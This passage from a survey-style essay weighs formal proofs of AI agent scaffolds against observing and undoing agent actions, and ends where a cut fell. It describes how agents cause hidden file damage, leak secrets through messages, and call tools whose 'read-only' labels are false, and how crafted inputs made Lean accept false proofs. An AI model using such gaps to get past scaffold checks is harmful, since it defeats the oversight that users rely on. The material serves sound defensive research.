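Fetzer's argument shows only that proofs are conditional. It gives no reason to think the condition often fails. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, McCarthy (1989) remarks that everyone would be much better off if machine error were the usual reason programs fail to meet their specifications.

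Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, makes a more practical version of the argument that is harder to answer. He asks how a buyer can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with the same wiring and no back door. Someone who uses an agent over the internet cannot inspect the machine. Dickson concludes that such proofs would also need continuous physical inspection. VET's evidence about which agent produced an output is one attempt to address this problem.

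### Nobody can prove the model of the world

Smith's own main argument survives even if the hardware is perfect:

1. A proof about a system's effects uses a model of its surroundings.
2. Every usable model leaves things out.
3. Logic can compare a program with the model, but there is no theory for comparing the model with the world.
4. So something left out can cause an accident, and the proof will give no warning of it.

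Smith points out that traffic lights that detect cars by their metal often miss bicycles, and recalls once seeing a light turn green for the crossing traffic while a slow tractor was still halfway over the junction. Simulation doesn't help, because programmers build the simulator from the same model. Only using the system in its real setting tests the model, so Smith considers a proof at best insurance on top of experience.

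Ladkin objects to Smith's suggestion that all abstraction distorts, because a description can leave things out and still be true. "My jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions its size. Ladkin adds that anyone who can tell that a model fits the world badly must have some other access to the world, and could use it to write a better specification directly. These are fair objections, and Ladkin also shows that some systems, such as a program that does pure arithmetic, need no doubtful model.

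But proofs about agents need a different kind of claim from the one about the jacket. "Nothing except the scaffold can delete this database" is a claim about everything the description leaves out, and one forgotten maintenance script can make it false. An agent can also change its environment as it works. It may install a program or write a message that leads a colleague to change a setting, so a description that was accurate at the first step may be wrong by the two-hundredth.

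Defenders can rightly say that all engineering rests on unproved premises and that people still rely on it. This puts proofs on a level with other engineering, but it does not show that their premises are safe. Bridge builders add margins for error and draw on long experience with steel, whereas a guarantee about deletion has no margin, because a single wrong label can break it. Barwise defends program verification against Fetzer but is much less confident about whole systems. He writes that modelling a computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake" compared with modelling users and their surroundings.

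Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) give the boldest reply in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that physical, digital and social systems can all be modelled precisely. They want dangerous equipment, such as machines that make DNA, to carry out only actions that have a checked proof of safety. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) aims to make harm "impossible according to the laws of physics".

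Dickson's essay is mainly an attack on this programme. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data is also missing. A team at Google took several years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs but sees much less evidence that it will soon supply the models they require.

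A reader who commented on Dickson's essay calls this unfair, since the proposal was to prove narrower things, for instance that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. Checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating a body. Scaffold proofs are similarly narrow. A database server is a human-made system with documented commands, so engineers can describe it far better than they can describe a virus, and Dickson's most striking examples do little to undermine proofs about it. However, a machine that refuses every pathogen on the list may still make a new one.

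Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list the missing pieces as research problems. Researchers still have to bound the error from treating a physical device as a computation, and prove that sensors would detect every physically possible attack. Their paper therefore describes what an answer to Smith would need, but most of that work remains to be done.

### The property may be the wrong one

Suppose the model is accurate in every detail. There is still this argument:

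1. A proof establishes the stated property and no other.
2. What people want includes conditions they never think to state.
3. No formal step compares the stated property with what they want.
4. So a system can satisfy its specification, in the world as well as on paper, and still do harm.

Smith gives the example of a program that should split a number $C$ into factors $A$ and $B$. The specification is $A \times B = C$, and a programmer proves that the program meets it. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. After the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the program might return −1 and −14. Smith also describes a refrigerator contract that specifies the temperature, power use, price and volume. A buyer would want the refrigerator not to fling objects across the room when the door opens, but wouldn't think to write that down.

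The gap between what is proved and what matters is widest where people are part of the system. Smith warns that designers who cannot predict the operators will specify only what the machine does internally. They will prove that it raises the voltage on a certain line by three volts, when they need it to launch a missile only if the attack is real. A proof that a human's approval is on record likewise covers only the machine's internal behavior.

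McCarthy distinguishes *illocutionary* from *perlocutionary* specifications, much as Jackson distinguishes specifications from requirements. For a program that directs landings at an airport, the illocutionary specification defines when the program may clear a plane to land. The perlocutionary specification is that planes land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and obedient pilots. Like Jackson, McCarthy would link the two through a description of the world, here a theory of pilots and planes. Ladkin handles operators similarly, by proving that the system is safe if they follow their own specification. Either method makes an unstated assumption about the world explicit, and Smith's argument about models then applies to that assumption.

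The remaining risk is a condition that nobody thought of. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep humans in charge of specifications, use AI to help find omissions, and start with properties that are easy to state. One of their examples is that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so even this property falls short of what the computer's owner wants. Ladkin concedes that there is no equivalent of adding "or the hardware has failed" for a mistaken requirement. McCarthy recommends redundant specifications, which state what is wanted in more than one way, and Smith grants that attempting a proof often exposes muddled thinking. Redundant specifications and proof attempts both reduce the number of omissions, but neither shows when none are left.

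The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer in 1989, later took a position close to Smith's. In a passage quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". This is consistent with her earlier rejection of the claim that verification is impossible.

### How verified code goes wrong in practice

Programmers encounter the problems these arguments describe as ordinary bugs. Hillel Wayne's *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) sorts such bugs into invalid proofs, wrong properties and false assumptions, much as Moon and Varshney sort failures. Wayne thinks errors in the proof checker are far rarer than the other causes.

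Leftpad is an example of proving the wrong property. It is a small function that adds characters in front of a text until it reaches a given width. Several people have published verified versions, but most of their proofs concern the number of characters, while users care about the width on the screen. A Hebrew letter with several marks counts as several characters but takes up one space, so the verified program adds too little padding. The better property is hard to prove because it depends on a text standard whose core specification is 1,243 pages long. It may also be impossible to state, because the width depends on the font too.

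Wayne considers false assumptions the most important and most subtle cause of failures in verified code. The code may rely on an outside service that the vendor can change after the proof is finished, so verification cannot be a one-off job. A false assumption removes the proof's guarantee, but it doesn't always cause a failure, because programmers sometimes add assumptions only to make a proof easier.

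One bug can fit two categories, as with the database whose label was out of date. Binary search is a method for finding an item in a sorted list. For years, programmers relied on informal proofs of it that treated integers as unlimited in size. But computers often use fixed-size integers, and the sum of two large ones can overflow. Wayne files this bug under wrong properties but accepts that one could equally call it a false assumption.

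### From "conditional" to "most of the risk"

Smith's argument about models and the argument about properties could show that most of the risk remains, but only with an empirical premise about how often such failures occur. Leveson asserts this premise for software accidents in general, and Dickson offers a figure. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

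That figure doesn't apply to agents, because a lander has nothing like a language model, which might output a request for any action. If bad requests from the model are a common cause of damage, the proof removes much more than a fifth of the risk.

Attackers also make the figure less reassuring because, unlike Martian weather, they search for the weakest assumption. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. The same reasoning applies to a gap between the model and the world. A label that is wrong once in ten thousand times matters little if requests arrive at random, but it matters a great deal if an attacker can find the wrong label and direct the agent to it.

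## The case for observing effects and undoing them

Advocates and critics of proofs both focus on what people can establish before an agent acts. People who take a third position doubt that anyone can know enough by then. They would let the agent act, record what changes, hold the changes back until someone has reviewed them, and restore the earlier state if something is wrong.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for observing and undoing the effects of language-model agents' actions. They argued that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that will produce it. Because this means reviewing actions after they happen, they wanted agents to have an undo function where possible. For effects that can't be undone, such as an email sent some time ago, they proposed "damage confinement", for instance letting the agent read email but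 not send it.

Being able to undo an agent's actions reduces the harm from a false assumption. If a delete tool removes more databases than described, the guarantee about deletions fails, but the loss is temporary as long as someone can restore the databases.

### Commands and their effects

Suppose an agent compiles a Rust program with the standard build command, `cargo build`, and the program uses malicious outside code. During the build, this code reads the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers, and changes the user's command-line settings. Anyone approving the command beforehand sees only `cargo build`.

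The example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which also collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Filtering commands does not solve the problem, because there are too many ways to do the same thing. A filter against deletion has to catch `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many others.

All of those deletions go through the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and finds files, so Zhong and colleagues put the controls there. Their system, YoloFS, is a Linux filesystem that sits on top of the ordinary one. It is named after "YOLO mode", in which users let an agent run without asking for approval.

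### How YoloFS works

YoloFS first stages changes, which means it keeps them apart from the real files:

1. Each command the agent runs sees YoloFS as the whole filesystem, so every file access passes through it.
2. When a command changes a file, YoloFS puts the new contents in a separate store and leaves the original alone. A table in memory records where the current contents of each path are, or that the path no longer exists. To the agent, the changes look real.
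3. YoloFS also writes each change to a journal. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and commits the changes, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent cannot commit its own changes.

Staging alone would lump together the changes from many commands. YoloFS therefore takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what that command did. If something seems to have gone wrong, the agent can "travel" back to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so the user can still inspect them, and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

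Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS also controls access. Each path has one of five policies: allow, deny, read-only, ask, or ask before writing. A path without its own policy inherits that of the nearest folder above it. When a command touches a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path and the operation. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access. The user can turn an answer into a rule for later accesses, so they don't have to write a complete policy before the agent starts.

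When the malicious build tries to read the SSH key, YoloFS stops and asks the user, who can refuse. The altered settings exist only in the staging area. After the command finishes, the agent sees the attempted read and the altered settings, goes back one snapshot and looks for other code to use.

### What the YoloFS tests found

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 routine jobs such as formatting code or clearing out build files. In each job, the script or program that did the work also damaged other files. Sometimes the agent could have discovered this by reading a short script, but in other jobs the damage came from a chain of scripts or a compiled program. The prompts did not tell the agent to look for damage.

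Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it examined the program's contents and asked the user before continuing. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of the 11. For example, after running the code formatter, it saw that two source files had changed and two documents were missing. It restored the previous snapshot and only then read the script.

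In the remaining 3 tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and a repair tool reset two settings files. The agent thought both results were what the user had asked for. YoloFS had staged the changes, so the real files were still intact and a user could have rejected the changes, though the experiment did not test whether users would.

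YoloFS thus moves the assumption about human approval to the end of the session. The person sees a list of changed files, which is much more informative than a command, but the list can be very long: in a separate speed test based on work on the Linux kernel, one commit covered more than 100,000 files. In the 11 tasks, by contrast, unexpected changes were easy to spot because the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code.

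A second test used 112 harmless tasks, each a single operation such as copying or searching files. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex completed every task and also averaged 0.4 requests. Its sandbox asks for approval only when a command has to run outside it. In the damaging tasks, though, Codex asked for approval of commands without showing their hidden effects. The simulated user in the 112 tasks approved every request, so the request counts measure interruptions but not the quality of anyone's decisions.

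The reduction in approval requests may not extend far beyond files. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. They replayed 1,209 attack-free runs recorded from two agent benchmarks. A gate based on these classes would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Saving copies of files in advance removed only one of those requests.

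### Holding back messages and API calls

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends staging to actions that reach other people and services. It makes local changes in a shadow copy and puts messages and API calls (requests to other programs) in an outbox. Before anything leaves the outbox, Cordon checks the whole task, including which results each message draws on.

For example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is reasonable, and the leak is visible only to someone who traces the message back through the summary to the key. In 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent broke the rules every time. Versions of existing defences caught 14 of the violations before they took effect, and Cordon caught all 45.

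An outbox delays irreversible actions but does not make them reversible. Once Cordon releases a message, it can only keep a record and help with compensation. Some actions also cannot wait in the outbox because the agent needs their results to continue. For example, an agent may need a flight's confirmed arrival time before it can book a hotel, and it cannot get that time until the flight request is sent.

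### Checking a proof's assumptions during the run

Staging protects people from some surprises, but it does not show whether a proof still applies. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a way to check this for software-controlled machines, such as cars and robots. The system measures whether the model has fitted the world so far in the current run, so nobody has to show that it always fits. This partly answers Smith's objection that logic cannot compare a model with the world.

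Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a water tank. Let $x$ be the water level, $m$ the maximum and $f$ the flow into the tank, which is negative when water drains out. The controller measures the level and chooses a new flow at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. In the model, the level rises at exactly the rate $f$. If the controller always chooses $f$ between $-1$ and $(m-x)/\varepsilon$, the tank cannot overflow before the next measurement. They prove that the level in the model then stays between 0 and $m$.

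A real valve may stick, so they derive a condition to check while the tank is running:

1. They take two successive measurements, and write the later values with a plus sign: level $x^+$, flow $f^+$ and elapsed time $t^+$.
2. They ask a theorem prover to show that the model can get from the earlier measurement to the later one. The prover cannot show this for arbitrary numbers, since many pairs of measurements do not fit the model.
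3. The attempt reduces the question to arithmetic. The prover disposes of whatever is always true, and the rest becomes the runtime check.

For the tank, the check is

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon} \;\land\; x^+ = x + f^+ t^+ \;\land\; x \ge 0 \;\land\; x^+ \ge 0 \;\land\; 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon$$

or in words: the controller chose a permitted flow, the level changed as that flow predicts, the level was never negative, and the controller ran on time. A leak or a stuck valve would make the second condition false. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a safe state and every pair of successive measurements passes, every measured state is safe.

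A simpler check, that $x$ is at most $m$, fails only after the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex has three monitors designed to act sooner. The controller monitor checks each choice of flow before the valve moves and replaces a bad choice with one that has a safety proof. The model monitor compares the measured level with the model's prediction. The prediction monitor calculates whether a limited departure from the model could make the next state unsafe, and if so, switches to the safe fallback.

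A monitor can guarantee that the fallback will come in time only if there is a limit on how far the real tank can depart from the model. Without that limit, Mitsch and Platzer promise only the best available effort. The monitors also need some tolerance for inexact sensors, because a check that requires perfect agreement would keep triggering the fallback.

A later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), explains why timing matters. A system can replace a bad decision before carrying it out, but it learns that its model was wrong only from the physical consequences, and there is "no way of reverting time". Unlike a water tank, software can sometimes undo its own effects, so an error that a runtime check finds after an action may still be reversible.

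### Runtime checks for the database agent

An engineer could apply the same method to the agent that removes old test databases. Suppose the proof assumes that labels are still right when the deletion happens and that each delete call removes one database. Let $d$ be the database to delete, $D$ the set of databases before the call and $D^+$ the set afterwards. Let $c(d)$ be the number of connections to $d$ from the live website. For a deletion without approval, the scaffold would check

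$$\text{before: } \text{label}(d) = \text{test} \,\land\, c(d) = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } D^+ = D \setminus \{d\}$$

The check before the call covers the case where a colleague has connected the website to a database labeled "test". The scaffold finds an open connection, blocks the deletion and notifies the engineer. Blocking is a good fallback here because the only harm is a delay.

The check after the call detects when a delete tool also removes other databases on the same server. This is too late to save those databases, but the check can stop the agent from making another call. The engineer could make recovery possible by having the tool take databases offline and keep their data for a week before erasing it.

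If the name "orders" refers to one database in the scaffold and another in the delete tool, the second check helps only if $D$ identifies each database by its server and name. Otherwise the check may mix up the same two databases. Neither check would detect a careless approval, since the agent deletes exactly the database that the person approved. The week offline would help in that case, because customers would probably complain well before the week ended.

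These checks add assumptions. The website might connect just after the scaffold counts the connections. A billing program that runs once a month would have no connection open on most days, so $c(d)=0$ does not prove that nobody needs the database.

### When undo fails

Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write the recorded state back. Finally, the changed state must not have been seen or acted on by any outsider.

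Restoring a saved copy can destroy later work, even when the copy is perfect. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a person edited it later, and a recovery program then restored the original copy. The person's work was lost in all eight cases. A program that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. Similarly, deleting a database table that an agent had created returned the database to its original state but destroyed a row that someone else had added in the meantime.

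Waghmare and Sufi also tested Git's documented way of undoing a commit. When the commit completed a merge of two branches, the undo restored the branch and the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. L3M's assumption about this command still held, because it requires only that the branch return to its earlier state. L3M's proved undo covers edits made through its own file tools. The undo in YoloFS covers file changes by any command that runs inside it, but is supported only by tests.

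Software that restarts an interrupted agent can repeat steps the agent has already completed, so a customer pays twice if the repeated step is a payment. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks that save an agent's progress so it can continue after a crash or a pause for approval. After a crash, LangGraph, one of the five, repeated work it had recorded as complete. CrewAI also repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation.

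Khan also had several processes try to resume the same paused step at the same time. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the step, so a single approval produced several effects. Khan's fix lets one process claim the approval and blocks the others before they act.

### Effects that nobody can take back

A refund may compensate for a wrong payment, but it takes time and often someone else's cooperation. The owner of a leaked password can change it, but cannot take back what a thief has already learned by using it. Deleting a message does not help once people have read it. Waghmare and Sufi classify disclosure as irreversible for this reason. Of the 536 tools in their catalogue, 203 do more than read, and Waghmare and Sufi label 115 of those irreversible. They produced these draft labels with AI assistance, and no independent reviewers have confirmed them.

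Undo is also rare in current research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works offer any way to roll back. Even fewer can undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment.

For such actions, someone has to set a limit beforehand. YoloFS does this with rules about reading files, and Patil and colleagues do it with damage confinement. A rule such as "the agent never reads this file" has to hold whatever the model writes, so it is a natural candidate for a scaffold proof. Undo is more useful inside a general-purpose command line, where a proof about permitted calls does little to establish which files they will change.

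### The trusted base of the observing layer

Anyone who relies on YoloFS has to trust about 2,700 lines of C inside the Linux kernel, 8,000 lines of Rust outside it, the kernel itself, and the hook that sends each of the agent's commands through YoloFS. If the hook misses a command, that command can change the real files. Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS but did not prove it correct. YoloFS covers only the filesystem, so if a command deletes a database on another computer, the user's review will not include the deletion.

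Researchers can also prove parts of an observing layer correct. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) turns ModelPlex monitors into programs with proofs that reach down to the executable code. The team used a second theorem prover to check the one that produces the monitors, and tried the result on commodity robots. The safety argument then depends on the physical surroundings behaving as modelled, which the monitors check during the run. An equivalent monitor for the database agent would still have to rely on the server's count of its own connections.

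## Where faults in formally verified software have been found

Testers have looked for faults in software with machine-checked proofs, and their results bear on the dispute about scaffold proofs. Advocates expect proved code to be free of the faults its theorems rule out, while sceptics expect problems from whatever the theorems assume, and both can be right about the same program.

### Testing the proved code itself

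Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. They built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether the results differed. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

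One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its optimising stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in its unproved front end, which prepares the source code for those stages. One made the compiled program treat −1 as larger than 1. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the size limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced numbers that were too large, and the next program in the chain rejected them.

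Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's optimising stages. This is strong evidence because Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to find bugs in such stages, found them in all the other compilers, and ran it on CompCert for about six years of processor time. Partly in response to their reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to more of the front end.

A test in April 2026 had a similar result. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression program, in Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes how the blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then had Claude attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed a target large numbers of unusual inputs,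 for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 executions, they found no memory errors in the verified code.

They did find two faults outside the verified code. One is in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which has no theorems and doesn't check the size given in a header. If the header of a 156-byte file gives a size of several exabytes, lean-zip crashes trying to reserve that much memory. An attacker could use such a file to make a program unavailable to its users, which is called denial of service.

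The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes. If $n$ was close to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to about 23, so the program could write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. Lean's developers fixed this heap overflow within days, in version 4.29.1 (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.29.1*, 2026). L3M is also written in Lean, so its guarantees depend on this runtime too.

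The lean-zip test is weaker evidence for proofs than the CompCert test. Csmith tested for wrong answers, whereas the fuzzers tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, which Lean largely prevents even in code that has no theorems proved about it. The result therefore supports the choice of Lean as a language more than the theorem about compression.

### Where proved code meets the network and the disk

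*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang et al., 2017) examines three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, each of which runs one service on several computers. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of a service in agreement even if some computers crash. Chapar stores data and is supposed to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause, such as a reply without the message it answers.

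Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, and built a fuzzer that dropped or duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the code that connects the proved part to clients, disks and the network. Two were in specifications, and three were in verification tools.

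Some of the shim bugs were serious. Verdi's server used line breaks to separate commands but did not handle line breaks inside a command's arguments, so it could read one request as several. Agent scaffolds also parse text into commands. Verdi's recovery code deleted the old saved copy of its data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between those steps lost data. Code like this also needs testing wherever people rely on undo.

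Chapar's developers stated that their proof assumed a reliable network, but the shim, the code around the proof, used UDP, which may lose or repeat packets. A repeated packet could overwrite a new value with an old one. The developers replied that the guarantee holds if the explicit assumptions about communication hold.

In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems in real use and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They suggest the difference arises because a proved component can violate its property only if the programmer makes a mistake in the code and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it.

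The same sample also gives grounds for scepticism, because the 12 protocol bugs were only about 2% of the 555 reports, while storage and management tools accounted for 70%. The verified prototypes lacked many of those features, so proofs of the protocols would have left most of the reported bugs in place.

Proved code can fail in ways its theorem doesn't cover. One Verdi function, generated from proved code, crashed when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory needed to compute it.

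### Mistakes in specifications

IronFleet's server carried out repeated requests only once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn the feature off, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug, because their definition of the guarantee did not include the feature. In a Chapar example, a check ran only when the condition it tested was already true, so it could never fail.

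*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified source code, and its compiler adds 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified code, for example where it handles differences between processors.

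Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library from his company. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) disputed this the same day. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), also from Symbolic Software, later counted 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in verified specification and proof code. They included a false proof about how the library converts data to bytes and a wrong definition of multiplication that undermined other proofs.

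The two companies are in a public dispute, so neither is a neutral judge of how serious these faults are. But if Kobeissi's count is right, almost a third of the faults were in the part users had most reason to trust.

### A false proof with a check mark

A verification tool can also report success when it has proved nothing. IronFleet's build program stopped reading after the message that verification had finished, so it missed the crash message that followed. When the prover crashed, the build program accepted any program, including one that asserted something false. IronFleet came with mismatched library files that caused this crash.

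In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying its blue check marks beside a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A genuine proof in Lean takes 13 million lines. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the company's account, traces the fault to a function that cuts a piece out of a string. Lean has a logical definition of this function for proofs and compiled code for running programs. Given a request for one byte at an enormous position, the definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole original string.

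A Lean proof can run compiled code and take the result as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. The false proof used the logical definition to show that the piece was empty and the compiled code to show that it was not. Any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from a contradiction. Lean's kernel worked correctly, but one of the axioms it received was false.

Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists both fixes.

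Trail of Bits did not report running an independent checker on the proof. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, external checkers cannot check this kind of proof because they have no access to the compiler, so they could neither have confirmed the theorem nor located the fault in the string function. A simpler check that does reveal the problem is to have Lean list the axioms behind the theorem. The list contained one more than the standard three, an assumption that anyone relying on the check marks would have missed.

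Other faults in 2026 were in Lean's kernel itself. In July, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed both the kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. skybrian-links.exe.xyz's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each. OpenAI's internal models then found three more bugs that let Lean accept a false statement, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Nanoda also accepted one of the resulting false proofs.

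All three of OpenAI's routes require deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt proofs that people write in good faith. They matter more for a scaffold like L3M, in which agents write programs that are admitted only if they pass Lean's checks. In 2025, Wayne could reasonably describe faults in proof checkers as very rare, but AI models have since become good at finding them.

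### How the two sides read the record

Bhargavan thinks proofs eliminate whole classes of bugs from large parts of a program, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Fonseca and colleagues applied this idea in a set of tests called PK, which skips the proved code and targets the code at its edges, typically a few hundred lines. PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs in their study.

Kobeissi emphasises what users believe when they hear that a library is verified. He uses "verification theatre" for the gap between claims that a library is verified and what its proofs cover. He found that Amazon's verified cryptographic library had the same types of failure, but that the two projects differed greatly in how clearly they document what their proofs cover and in whether they rerun the proofs when code changes.

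These readings agree about where most of the faults are but differ on how much credit a proof deserves when the whole program can still fail. The studies cannot settle that disagreement because none compared a verified program with an otherwise identical unverified one. They provide good evidence that a proof removes the faults it covers, but they don't estimate what share of all faults that is.

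### Why agents are a harder case

IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three distributed systems, and it was the only one with no shim bugs. Most of an agent, by contrast, is unverified. The verified part may be a small program that checks requests, while outside services do nearly all the work. If faults tend to occur where verified code meets unverified code, an agent has many more places where they can occur.

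Those places are also harder to test. UDP's rules are public and stable, so Fonseca and colleagues could imitate lost and repeated packets as often as they liked. A live service may change at any time, and a tester cannot send it a hundred million strange requests if each one might charge a customer. Testers also cannot run a fuzzer on the person who approves deletions, and none of the programs in these studies included a human approver.

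However, the faults that a scaffold proof prevents may be much more common than those CompCert's proofs prevent, because a language model is less reliable than a careful compiler programmer.

Some of the testing methods also work for agent scaffolds. For the database agent, an engineer could delete the line that checks for a person's approval and run the verifier again. If the proof still passes, the specification is missing the most important rule. The engineer could also give the verifier a plainly false statement to check that it can still reject one. Both tests take minutes and need no access to a live service, but they cover only the specification and the proof tools. Testing the four assumptions requires examining the tools, calls, surroundings and people themselves.

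## Whether tools do what their descriptions say

A scaffold sends a request to a tool and gets a reply. Between the two, a program runs that the scaffold's proof does not cover, so the proof has to start from a contract for that program. The contract has three parts:

- The precondition $P$ is what must be true before the call. For the delete tool, a database with the given name must exist.
- The result $Q$ is what the call achieves. Afterwards the database is gone, and the reply confirms it.
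- The list of side effects $M$ contains everything the call may change. For the delete tool, it contains that one database.

Let $x$ be the call's arguments, $r$ the reply, and $s$ and $s'$ the state of the world before and after. The tool assumption is then that every call satisfies

$$P(s,x)\;\Rightarrow\; Q(s,x,r,s') \;\land\; \forall \ell \notin M(x):\ s'(\ell)=s(\ell)$$

where $\ell$ stands for anything a tool might affect, such as a file, a database or a bank balance. The last part is the most demanding. A developer can write $Q$ by thinking about what the tool is for, but $M$ has to be complete, and one forgotten cleanup routine makes it false.

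### A read-only tool that writes

Suppose the engineer gives the database agent a third tool, which runs queries so that the agent can look inside a database before proposing to delete it. Its label is "read-only", and the scaffold lets read-only calls through without approval. The proof that no query deletes a production database goes like this:

1. The scaffold passes the query on without asking anyone, because the tool's label is "read-only".
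2. A tool with that label changes nothing, so $M(x)=\varnothing$ for every query $x$.
3. Therefore $s'(\ell)=s(\ell)$ for every $\ell$, and every production database that existed before the call still exists after it.
4. So the call has not deleted a production database without approval.

Step 1 is a fact about the scaffold, step 2 is the tool assumption, and steps 3 and 4 are logic. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tool in public use for which step 2 would be false. According to its description, the tool executes queries "safely" on a salaries database, but its code runs any command in SQL, the standard database language, and saves the changes. If the model writes a command that deletes data, step 2 fails and the conclusion no longer follows.

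A tool with a real read-only mode can also fail to enforce it. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent the same call to two releases of DBHub, a program that connects agents to databases. Version 0.22.6 refused the call as a read-only violation in all five runs. Version 0.22.2 changed the database despite being in read-only mode. The tool's description did not differ in any relevant way between the two releases.

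### How often descriptions and code disagree

In MCP, a program that offers tools is a "server". Shi and colleagues compared the description and the code of tools from 2,214 public servers written in Python. They count the tool's name and the format of its arguments as part of the description, since the model sees these too. For a tool $T$, let $\Phi$ be what it does and $\Psi$ its effects on its surroundings, with "claim" for the description and "act" for the code. They define description-code inconsistency (DCI) as

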